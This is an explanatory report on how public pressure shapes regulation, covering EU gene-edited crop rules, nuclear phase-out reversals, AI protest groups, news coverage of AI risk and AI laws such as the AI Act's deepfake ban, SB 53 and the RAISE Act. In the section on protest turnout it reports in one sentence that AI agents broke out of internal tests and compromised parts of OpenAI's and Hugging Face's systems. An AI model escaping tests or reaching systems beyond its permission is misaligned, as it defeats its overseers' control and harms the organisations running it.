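| Kind of plant | Safety assessment and authorisation | GM label on food | Can a country ban growing it? | Allowed in organic farming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | No, only a check that it qualifies | No, but seed bags carry a label | No | No |
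| Category 2 | Yes, with data requirements adapted to the plant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transgenic | Yes, under the old rules | Yes | Yes | No |

Some requirements are also eased for category 2 plants. Authorities can waive post-approval monitoring if they can justify it, and an authorisation normally becomes permanent when first renewed. But category 1 matters most commercially. The campaign group Testbiotech, in *Carte blanche for a disruptive technology?* (2026), estimates that more than 90% of edited plants could skip mandatory environmental risk assessment.

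Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against the EU law on new genomic techniques in the Council in April 2026, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques*. The opponents' statements, in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques* (2026), mostly repeat the demands of the 1990s. Austria objected to dropping the risk assessment for category 1 plants, Croatia wanted countries to be able to ban the plants, and Slovakia mainly objected to the lack of labels. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, which had opposed the first GM crops, also opposed the law.

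### Why the rules changed

The evidence for the obvious explanation, falling public concern, is weaker than it looks. ISAAA, a group that promotes crop biotechnology, reported in *2019 Eurobarometer Reveals Most Europeans Hardly Care About GMOs* that concern had fallen from 66% in 2010 to 27% in 2019, but the two surveys asked different questions. The first asked how worried people were about each hazard in turn, while the second asked them to pick their main concerns from a list. Answers that people gave without a list changed much less. In 2010, 8% mentioned GMOs, according to an industry briefing republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, and 6% did in 2025, according to Eurobarometer's *Food safety* (2025). When shown a list in 2025, 25% chose GM ingredients, almost the same as in 2019.

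So concern probably didn't collapse while the EU was writing the new law, but few people connected the two. Only 37% had heard of techniques such as genome editing in food production, and 9% chose them as a main worry. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) points out that Europeans almost never find authorised GM products on their plates. The thermostat model would predict this, since supermarkets had already given shoppers most of what they wanted.

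In 2024, researchers at the University of Bayreuth convened a citizen jury on these crops. After looking closely at the issue, the jury recommended listing the crops separately on ingredient labels and refusing patents on them. The final law does neither. One jury is weak evidence of European opinion, but its recommendations fit the idea that public attention had fallen more than preferences had changed.

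The difference in technology explains which plants the law exempts better than politicians losing interest in GM food does, since transgenic crops stay under the old rules. Laboratories often can't tell an edited plant from one that mutated naturally, so the old requirement to supply a detection method was hard to meet. Scientists still disagree about safety. In DW's *CRISPR gene-editing for crops* (2026), Detlef Weigel of the Max Planck Institute for Biology said there was no convincing reason to treat edited plants like transgenic ones, while Michael Antoniou of King's College London said editing causes unintended damage elsewhere in the DNA.

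Science doesn't explain all of the law, though. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide can't enter category 1, however small the change. These two traits are found on 99% of the land planted with GM crops, according to figures Ely and colleagues cite. The regulation's stated reason for the herbicide exclusion is the risk of resistant weeds and heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique", yet a conventionally bred plant with the same trait needs no such authorisation. The exclusion looks like a holdover from the earlier fight, when Danish and Austrian officials raised this objection.

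By 2026, governments stressed competitiveness most when arguing for the EU's new gene editing rules. The Council said the law would reduce dependence on foreign suppliers and put European companies on an equal footing with their rivals, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026). Large seed companies such as Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva had wanted rules like these for over a decade, according to AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules*. But the EU was also losing biotechnology investment in the 1990s, and it tightened its rules anyway. The competitiveness argument seems to have worked this time because public opposition was too quiet to outweigh it.

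The concessions in the final text also suggest quiet politics. The most contested issue in the negotiations was small plant breeders' fear that patents would push them out of the market. The breeders got a patent disclosure requirement, a code of conduct on licensing and a study of the effects, due within a year. Organic farmers kept their ban on edited plants. Shoppers, who had no comparable trade association, got no label on category 1 food. Members of Parliament tried to restore patent limits and add labelling just before the vote, but they fell short of the absolute majority they needed (Bosse 2026, *EU Parliament rejects last-minute patent amendments and passes NGT Regulation*).

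### The nuclear reversals

Nuclear power is a different case because public attention shifted rather than simply fading. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made gas scarce and expensive, and many people who had worried about reactors began to worry about their electricity bills.

A 2003 Belgian law banned new reactors and required existing ones to close after 40 years. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a government that included the Greens decided to keep the two newest reactors running for an extra ten years. When parliament repealed the law in 2025, ministers cited the need for secure supplies and low-carbon electricity. But five of the country's seven reactors had closed by the end of that year.

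Sweden started to retreat from its nuclear phase-out much earlier. After the 1980 referendum, parliament set 2010 as the deadline for closing every reactor. But in 2010 ten of the twelve were still running, and parliament allowed companies to replace old reactors. It later removed the limits on the number and location of reactors, and in May 2025 it approved state loans and price guarantees for new ones. The government argued that Sweden would need far more fossil-free electricity as industry and transport stopped using oil and coal.

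Swiss voters approved a ban on new reactors in 2017. The government later proposed lifting it, citing rising demand, climate targets and the war in Ukraine, and the National Council has since backed the proposal. Italians rejected nuclear power in referendums in 1987 and 2011, each held within two years of a major accident. In 2025 Giorgia Meloni's cabinet approved a bill to allow new kinds of reactor, citing energy security and emissions. That bill and Denmark's study of small reactors were both much smaller steps than Belgium's repeal.

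Germany's nuclear phase-out held even though the public had turned against it. When the last three reactors closed in April 2023, about six in ten Germans said in a poll for the broadcaster ARD that the decision was wrong. The Christian Democrats promised before the 2025 election to look into restarting the reactors, but their coalition agreement with the Social Democrats did not include this. The companies that had run the plants didn't want to run them again, and workers were already dismantling them.

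### What made some rules stick

Closing the plants protected Germany's nuclear phase-out more than any law could. Extending the life of a running reactor, as Belgium did, requires safety upgrades and a deal with the owner. Once the staff have left and the equipment has been dismantled, reversing the policy means paying for a new plant. A legal ban is easier to lift, but lifting it may change little for years if utilities are as hesitant as Axpo in Switzerland.

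Firms that have adapted to a rule often come to defend it. European companies that sell GM-free food opposed the EU law deregulating new GMOs because it makes it harder for them to guarantee that their products are GM-free. GMWatch's *Reactions to EU deregulation of new GMOs* (2026) includes complaints from two of their associations. Seed companies, however, never stopped lobbying against the strict rules, which had cost them sales for decades.

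A permanent agency also helps, as Downs expected. The American requirement that companies prove a drug works has lasted since 1962, and the FDA has reviewers who apply it whether or not the public remembers thalidomide. But an agency may come to support looser rules. The EU's food safety authority supplied much of the scientific case for relaxing the rules on gene-edited crops. Having a permanent staff also doesn't protect a rule from a hostile government. Dodd–Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau with funding that Congress didn't have to renew each year, but in 2025 the Trump administration told its employees to stop most of their work and tried to dismiss the great majority of them.

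An existing rule tends to survive when many bodies can block a change, whatever the public now thinks of it. This kept the old GM law in place for eight years after the court ruling, and it nearly blocked the new law too. In this kind of Council vote, an abstention counts against a law, and governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can stop it. By a rough count, the nine that voted against or abstained represented about 33.5%, so one more country the size of Greece would have been enough to block the law.

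## How strong is public pressure over AI, and what does it demand?

The EU loosened its rules on gene-edited crops when few people were paying attention, whereas attention to AI was rising in late 2026. Protests over AI were also growing, though they were still tiny compared with those of the anti-nuclear movement. Marches against the most advanced AI systems drew between two dozen people and perhaps a thousand. The only large march that autumn, in Edinburgh, opposed data centres, which house the computers that run AI.

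### The groups and their demands

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a network of national groups, in 2023. It wants to halt the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British branch's own account, proposes an international agency that would decide when companies could safely build more powerful systems. Any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman system. The branch thinks governments could enforce this because the supply chain for AI chips is so centralised. It also campaigns for smaller measures, such as making developers liable for harm, partly to build its credibility with politicians.

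Stop the AI Race, a San Francisco group led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, first asked the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if all the others credibly did the same, according to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026). By November 2026 it wanted the United States and China to sign a treaty banning superintelligence, AI that would exceed human cognitive abilities, as Zougla (2026) reported from an AFP dispatch. Both demands reflect the reasoning that a company or country that stops alone only lets its rivals get ahead.

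ControlAI concentrates on lobbying legislators one at a time. More than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems by December 2025.

Pull the Plug is newer and more concerned with the present. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, the group wants legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would study AI and decide how it should develop. Its website lists complaints including misinformation, surveillance, the use of copyrighted work and damage to the environment.

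Artists mainly object to companies training models on their work without permission or payment. In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, released a silent album against a British proposal to allow such training unless copyright owners opted out. Unions have mostly sought a say over how employers use AI. American screenwriters won contract limits on AI after a 148-day strike in 2023.

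Opponents of data centres are the most local of these groups. Scotland has more than 20 proposals for AI data centres, and the largest now operating there has a capacity of 12 megawatts. Fakti.bg's *6,000 people protest against AI data centers in Edinburgh* (2026) reports that developers waiting for grid connections have requested 8.9 gigawatts, more than twice Scotland's peak winter demand. One developer wants to build a centre the size of 40 football pitches beside Auchtertool, a village of about 635 people, according to Lebanon24's summary of a Guardian column. The campaigners want ministers to halt projects until there has been a national discussion, and the Scottish Government has since announced a freeze on approvals of up to a year.

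### Where the aims conflict

A pause on frontier development would do little for most of the other groups. Stop the AI Race wants to halt only the training of larger systems and leave existing ones in use, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. An illustrator whose drawings are already in the training data would gain nothing from that. A law making companies pay illustrators would not satisfy PauseAI, because a rich company could pay and continue development.

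Local residents and PauseAI may both oppose data centres, which are needed to train frontier models, but they want different outcomes. Moving the project elsewhere would be a win for the residents of Auchtertool but not for PauseAI, which gains only if nobody builds. The residents' objections to noise and lost countryside would apply just as much to a centre that had nothing to do with AI. Other opponents want to stop the whole industry. Common Dreams' *Down With Data Centers* carries a call for protests in at least 30 countries on 23 and 24 January 2027 to break the data-centre boom everywhere.

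Unions could end up on either side of disputes over data centres. Claire Robertson of the Edinburgh Trade Union Council complained that the centres bring hardly any secure or unionised jobs, according to Savage Minds' *Scotland's Data Centre Boom*. A developer could try to meet that objection, and construction workers have more to gain from the building work than the neighbours do.

PauseAI and Pull the Plug disagree partly about who should decide. PauseAI states its demand in its name, which it regards as a safeguard against diluting the message. A citizens' assembly could vote against a pause. PauseAI UK also thinks that focusing on future AI lets it grow faster than groups that focus on existing harms. Lurken told Transformer that campaigners could address both. The groups marched together in February 2026, in equal numbers by PauseAI UK's account, and "slow down" was vague enough for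 everyone to support. That autumn each organised its own march, two weeks apart.

Disagreements over tactics have caused a worse split. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024, and that PauseAI says they did so because it would not let them break the law. Police arrested three Stop AI members in February 2025 for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. That November, the group announced that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It condemned him and warned the authorities. Simpson and colleagues found that tactics such as property damage can make moderate groups look better. But threats against a company's staff seem more likely to harm the moderates, as the violent protests of 1968 did in Wasow's study.

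### How many people turn out

The main protests of 2026 were these:

| Date | City | Organiser | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug | 300 at the peak, 500 over the day |
| March | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 |
| 11 July | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Over 200, or about 400 |
| 17 September | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Two dozen to about 50 |
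| 14 November | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 150 |
| 14 November | Edinburgh | Stop AI Data Centres Scotland | About 6,000 |
| 21 November | London | PauseAI UK | Hundreds, or about 1,000 |
| 5 December | London | Pull the Plug | Hundreds |

Reports differ on how many people attended PauseAI's rally on 21 November. ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) and the Russian news site Podmoskovye Segodnya, citing a TASS correspondent, put attendance at roughly 1,000. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* both say hundreds. None mentions a count, so the safest estimate is several hundred to 1,000. PauseAI UK says attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months. Starting from 300 in February, that would give a little over 700 by late November,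 which fits either report.

More than 30 organisations supported the march on 5 December, including Amnesty International UK and Extinction Rebellion, but the crowd was again in the hundreds, according to LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026). A News reports that opponents of data centres travelled to the march from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff.

PauseAI's London protests have grown since the first one, in 2023, which consisted of two people. Protests in San Francisco have not shown the same growth. The September protest there was small despite events that should have increased turnout. That summer, AI agents had broken out of internal tests and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newspapers were also reporting warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for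 Pause AI*, reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, put the crowd there at about two dozen, while La Notizia (2026) said about 50. The protest was on a Thursday morning, when most people are at work, but the Saturday protest in November was also smaller than the one in July.

Signing up is much easier than marching. Even if 1,000 people came on 21 November and all of them had joined in September, they would be at most one in twenty of that month's new supporters.

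PauseAI UK hopes for much larger marches. In one of its scenarios, an AI catastrophe frightens the public, the group calls a march, and a million people come. If turnout doubled every seven months from 300, it would not reach a million until the end of 2032, so the scenario depends mostly on the catastrophe. It gets some support from the German reaction to Chernobyl but none from the Dutch reaction.

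Protests over AI have been much smaller than the anti-nuclear marches of the 1980s. Up to 100,000 people marched on the reactor site at Brokdorf in February 1981, and the largest London rally about AI was perhaps a hundredth of that size. About a million people protested against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982.

The Edinburgh march against AI data centres is the exception. In *Thousands march to stop AI data centres*, Stanners (2026) puts attendance at over 6,000 on behalf of Friends of the Earth Scotland, which backed the march. LBC's *Thousands march through Edinburgh in protest against AI centres* says only "thousands". If 6,000 people marched, that is about 1,100 per million inhabitants in a country of about 5.5 million. By Koopmans and Duyvendak's figures, anti-nuclear protests between 1975 and 1989 drew an average of about 1,700 per million a year in West Germany and 600 in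 France, so the march drew nearly twice the French annual average. This compares one day of high turnout with a long-run average, but it does put the campaign against data centres in the same range as a serious national movement, unlike the campaign for a pause.

The likely reason is that a data centre affects a particular place. Twenty local campaigns joined the Edinburgh march, and most of their members can name the field they want to protect. By contrast, PauseAI (2026) asked marchers in London to influence the chief executives of a few companies over systems that do not exist yet.

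### Concern without votes

Many more people dislike AI than march against it. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 46% of American registered voters felt negatively about AI and 26% felt positively. In a Gallup poll in spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development.

Those answers measure what people prefer, but someone who wants AI rules may still vote on another issue. In the CBS News (2026) exit poll for the November 2026 midterm elections, the economy mattered most to voters, followed by democracy. Exit polls measure new issues imprecisely because they usually ask people to choose from a short list, and some voters who chose the economy may have been thinking of jobs they expected to lose to AI. Even so, these results give politicians little reason to think that AI rules decided many seats. Similarly,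 the Dutch public disliked reactors before Chernobyl but was more concerned with other issues.

AI influenced the elections most clearly through money. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It wants a single national framework instead of separate state laws. Meta set up its own committees for state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both sides relied on money from AI companies or their investors. PauseAI UK, by comparison, costs about £100,000 a year to run, and in spring 2026 it did not know how to pay for the second half of the year.

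One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill and was running for Congress. An advertisement from its network attacked him over his past job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. The donors presumably avoided the subject of AI rules because they did not expect voters to share their view. Spending on this scale can frighten legislators whatever voters think, even if the issue never becomes prominent, so it fits Culpepper's quiet politics better than it fits a contest over public opinion.

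Public attention to AI can change quickly. ETV Bharat reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for urgent regulation after a cyberattack that used AI hit the Department for Work and Pensions. Research by Social Change Lab, seen by Transformer, suggests that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make people regard AI as a threat.

### What the news covers

News coverage could explain which worries about AI become prominent. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 English-language articles about AI published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify the harms each article described, and it found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles. The model then sorted the harms into seven types of risk, and its results agreed well with the researchers'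 own on a sample of 300. The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that covered each of four types. An article could cover more than one.

| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
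| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |

Malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns, ranked first in four countries, and social and economic harm ranked first in the other two. Failures of AI systems themselves, a category that includes loss of control, appeared in about a fifth of American and Israeli articles.

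The AI risks that American outlets covered varied with their politics. Social, economic and environmental harm appeared in 25.7% of articles from right-wing outlets, compared with 36.7% on the left and 40.2% on the centre-right. Right-wing outlets covered malicious use (43.1%) and discrimination (36.1%) more often than any other group, and left-wing outlets came second on both. But right-wing outlets worried about companies making AI "woke", while left-wing outlets worried about AI spreading far-right propaganda or a mortgage algorithm rejecting black applicants. On safety failures, left-wing outlets wrote about unreliable chatbots and right-wing outlets wrote more about extinction. The right-wing group contained only about 460 articles, so its percentages are the least certain.

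*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same researchers, extended the work to 27 countries and 42,853 articles, using six categories that separated the environment from other social harms. Societal risks came first, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety, cognitive risks, existential risks and environmental risks.

The risks that people protested about in 2026 were therefore the two that the press had covered least, which agenda-setting theory would not predict. One explanation is that the articles studied end in October 2024, before the data-centre boom reached most of the places now protesting and before the incidents of summer 2026. The researchers could also read only a minority of the articles they found, partly because of paywalls. Another explanation is Zucker's argument, since a resident of Auchtertool can learn about a data centre from a planning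 notice.

How people talk about AI also depends on how they expect it to affect them. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT by 1.6 million users in 117 countries, from its launch on 30 November 2022 to 1 February 2023. They inferred each user's occupation and country, and judged whether each tweet was for or against ChatGPT. People in jobs that rely on programming or mathematics tweeted earlier and were more positive, while those in writing jobs tweeted later and were more sceptical. Users in more individualistic countries tended to tweet earlier and more critically.

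The conversation became more negative over those two months mainly because sceptics joined it; most of the early enthusiasts did not change their minds. Twitter users are an unusual group and the period is short, but the result is relevant to PauseAI UK's assumption that it will grow as improvements in AI convince more people. A movement can also grow when people who were always uneasy find a reason to speak. The artists and Scottish villagers seem more like these people, and a campaign can recruit them without first persuading them that AI might end the world.

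## Which AI rules followed public pressure, and which did not?

Governments wrote several of their most important AI rules before there were any large marches about AI, so those rules can't have been a response to marches. Later rules are harder to judge, because a law that comes soon after a scandal may have been ready beforehand. The best evidence is usually in the drafts, since a clause that appears or disappears within weeks of an outcry is easier to explain than a whole law.

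### The AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act regulates AI according to how people use it. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts strict duties on high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants, while leaving spam filters and most other software alone. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the proposal as mainly about common rules for the EU's single market. Civil society groups and some academics objected that it neglected fundamental rights, and Parliament tried to move the text toward protecting them during 2023, but this was ordinary lobbying that few voters followed.

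The proposed AI Act had no obvious place for a general-purpose model, which can do many different jobs. This gap was known before ChatGPT was released, although critics of the EU often say that ChatGPT exposed it. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, pointed out the gap in August 2021. Slovenia, which was chairing the Council of member states, suggested separate treatment for such models that November. The next chair, France, published a draft Article 4a on them on 13 May 2022, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Historic Timeline*. Industry associations responded with a joint paper, BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*.

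Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and helped shape these provisions, so he has an interest in showing that someone foresaw the problem. But IAPP's *Europe's rulebook for artificial intelligence takes shape* also credits France with raising the subject months before ChatGPT. The Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* dates the member states' agreed position to 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. That position already put some duties on providers of general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to settle the details later.

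The larger change came later. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and in June Parliament adopted a text with separate duties for the makers of foundation models, the large models that chatbots run on. France, Germany, Italy and Spain challenged Parliament's approach that autumn, and negotiators settled the dispute on 8 December after a 36-hour session. Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source providers are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks.

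Without ChatGPT, the EU's AI Act would probably still have placed some duties on general-purpose models, but it might not have created a special class for the most capable ones. The public had not demanded that class, since most people were trying the chatbot out rather than protesting about it. ChatGPT's popularity drew more attention to the issue but did not push every government towards stricter rules. France had proposed regulating these models in 2022, but a year later it was resisting the European Parliament's version. By then it had a promising developer of its own, Mistral AI, founded in April 2023.

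### The Grok scandal and the law that carried the ban

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) confirms that the proposal contained no ban on sexual deepfakes. In late December xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok. Within days, users of the social network X were using it to digitally undress real women and girls in photographs. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, estimated that users made at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January alone, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). One fake showed Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini.

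European officials first used existing laws. The Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok and opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reported that political groups in the European Parliament disagreed at first about whether the AI Act needed an explicit ban. Then 57 members of Parliament backed one. Among the governments, France and Spain led the push for it, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the Omnibus unless it included the ban.

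The Council added the ban on 10 March 2026, and the main groups in Parliament agreed to one the next day. The Next Web attributes the momentum partly to the Commission's admission that existing law did not prohibit AI systems capable of making such images. But it dates that admission to 11 March, a day after the Council acted, so the outrage was probably the main cause. Parliament's civil liberties committee approved its version a week later (Insurance Journal, 2026), and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Michael McNamara, who led that committee's work on the file, called the ban "something that our citizens expect of the co-legislators", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

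Article 5 of the AI Act, the list of prohibited practices, gained two additions, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. One prohibits AI systems that produce realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other prohibits systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the law if it sells a system for either purpose, or if its system lacks adequate safeguards and such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The second condition fits Grok closely, because Grok was a general chatbot not marketed for undressing people. The recitals explaining the ban, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), refer to "nudification" applications and an urgent need but do not name Grok.

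Such a ban might have come eventually without the scandal, because the AI Act already provided for an annual review of the prohibited list, although the Commission had missed its August 2025 deadline for one. The outcry determined the ban's timing and much of its wording. It also helped that the ban required little change from most companies. Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* quotes Markéta Gregorová, a member of Parliament who worked on the file, as saying that most AI providers already blocked these images. European supermarkets gave up GM soya easily for a similar reason.

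Deepfakes have provoked calls for legislation. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, which compiles news reports of harm involving AI. In about 9% of the cases, nobody could identify who had built or used the system. These unattributed cases, four-fifths of which involved deepfakes, made up 29% of the incidents with a recorded response. Richards and colleagues suggest that victims with nobody to hold responsible turn to legislators instead. In Westfield, New Jersey, parents organised and demanded action after fake nude images of female students circulated at a high school in 2023. One of the students and her mother later lobbied Congress, which passed the Take It Down Act in 2025. The Act makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.

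The Grok case only partly fits that explanation, because the chatbot's developer was known. The kind of harm may matter more than the lack of an identifiable culprit. Spain's government may have been among the first to want a ban because of a 2023 scandal in the town of Almendralejo, where somebody used an AI app to make naked images of girls. The database's percentages are a rough guide at best, because only 48 of its incidents had a recorded response and editors chose which incidents to include.

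The EU ban on sexualized deepfakes has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On the first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta that day what they were doing about such apps.

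### What else was in the Omnibus

The same law postponed the strict duties on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, education and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market when the duties take effect can largely avoid them unless its maker changes it significantly.

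The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network and eight other groups, attributes it to industry pressure. Both explanations have some merit. Companies can hardly follow unfinished standards, and Parliament and the Council rejected the Commission's more flexible plan, which would have delayed the duties until the standards were ready, and insisted on fixed dates. But late standards don't explain why the Omnibus also took AI in machinery out of most of the Act and left it to the separate law on machines. EDRi says that change followed heavy lobbying by industry and the German government, which is the more convincing explanation.

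The delay to the high-risk duties probably gave the ban's supporters their leverage. Anyone who wanted that delay needed the law in force before 2 August, so a threat by four governments to block the law was serious. The law entered into force on 27 July. Parliament had approved the longer deadlines and the ban together, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

EDRi objects that the ban made a deregulatory law look protective, and that the choice of harms reflected "whose experiences attract political and media attention". It points out that police and migration authorities may still use emotion recognition, a gap that resembles the neglect of radon in British workplaces. But campaigners did save one safeguard with little help from news coverage. The Commission had wanted companies to stop publicly registering systems they had exempted from the high-risk rules. After campaigners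 lobbied against this, the registration requirement survived, though companies need to enter less information.

### California tries twice

California's SB 1047 received far more attention than most state bills, including a great deal of media coverage and lobbying (MultiState, 2025), but it failed. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, hire independent auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, amid industry opposition.

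Newsom said he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and he convened researchers to advise him. Wiener introduced SB 53, a successor to the vetoed bill, in early 2025. The researchers' June report called for "targeted interventions", and Wiener's office then changed the bill to match the report more closely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto. The California Governor's Office (2025) featured the report prominently in its announcement.

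SB 53 is much milder. Large developers must publish how they plan to manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. They don't have to hire auditors or build in a way to shut a model down. Earlier drafts let the attorney general update the law's definitions. The final law instead has the state's technology department recommend updates, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) explains.

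Newsom's 2024 veto seems to conflict with Culpepper's rule that business power falls as salience rises, since business won when attention was at its height. The likely explanation is that the attention came mostly from technology companies, investors, AI researchers and the reporters who cover them. Newsom had little reason to fear losing votes over the veto, but the dispute made it harder for him to do nothing in 2025. The experts he appointed then influenced the text of SB 53 more than any campaign did, much as experts shaped the ozone treaty on a larger scale.

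### New York's RAISE Act

New York's version was stricter before the governor intervened. The legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the whole text with something nearly identical to SB 53 (City & State, 2025), and reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise. The bill's sponsors negotiated some of their provisions back, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fines fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

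Hochul signed the act on 19 December and a second law containing the changes in March 2026. The act applies from 1 January 2027. One of its sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes, celebrated it as a victory over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms", but the changes also favoured the companies. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the weaker text to pressure from the technology industry.

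That pressure was only part of the explanation, because Hochul also defied Washington by signing. Eight days earlier, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his preference for light national rules (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). Large majorities and general public support for AI safety rules may have made an outright veto embarrassing, but they did not protect the bill's text. Suffragists similarly had more influence over whether a bill advanced than over the final vote.

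### Chatbots, police cameras and data centres

Campaigners have done better in the United States where they could point to a death, a wrongful arrest or a building site.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a companion chatbot, a program that plays a friend or partner. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind it, Character.AI, that October. In January 2025 California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill to regulate companion chatbots, and Garcia campaigned for it. While the legislature was considering the bill, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died in April, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his suicide. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025.

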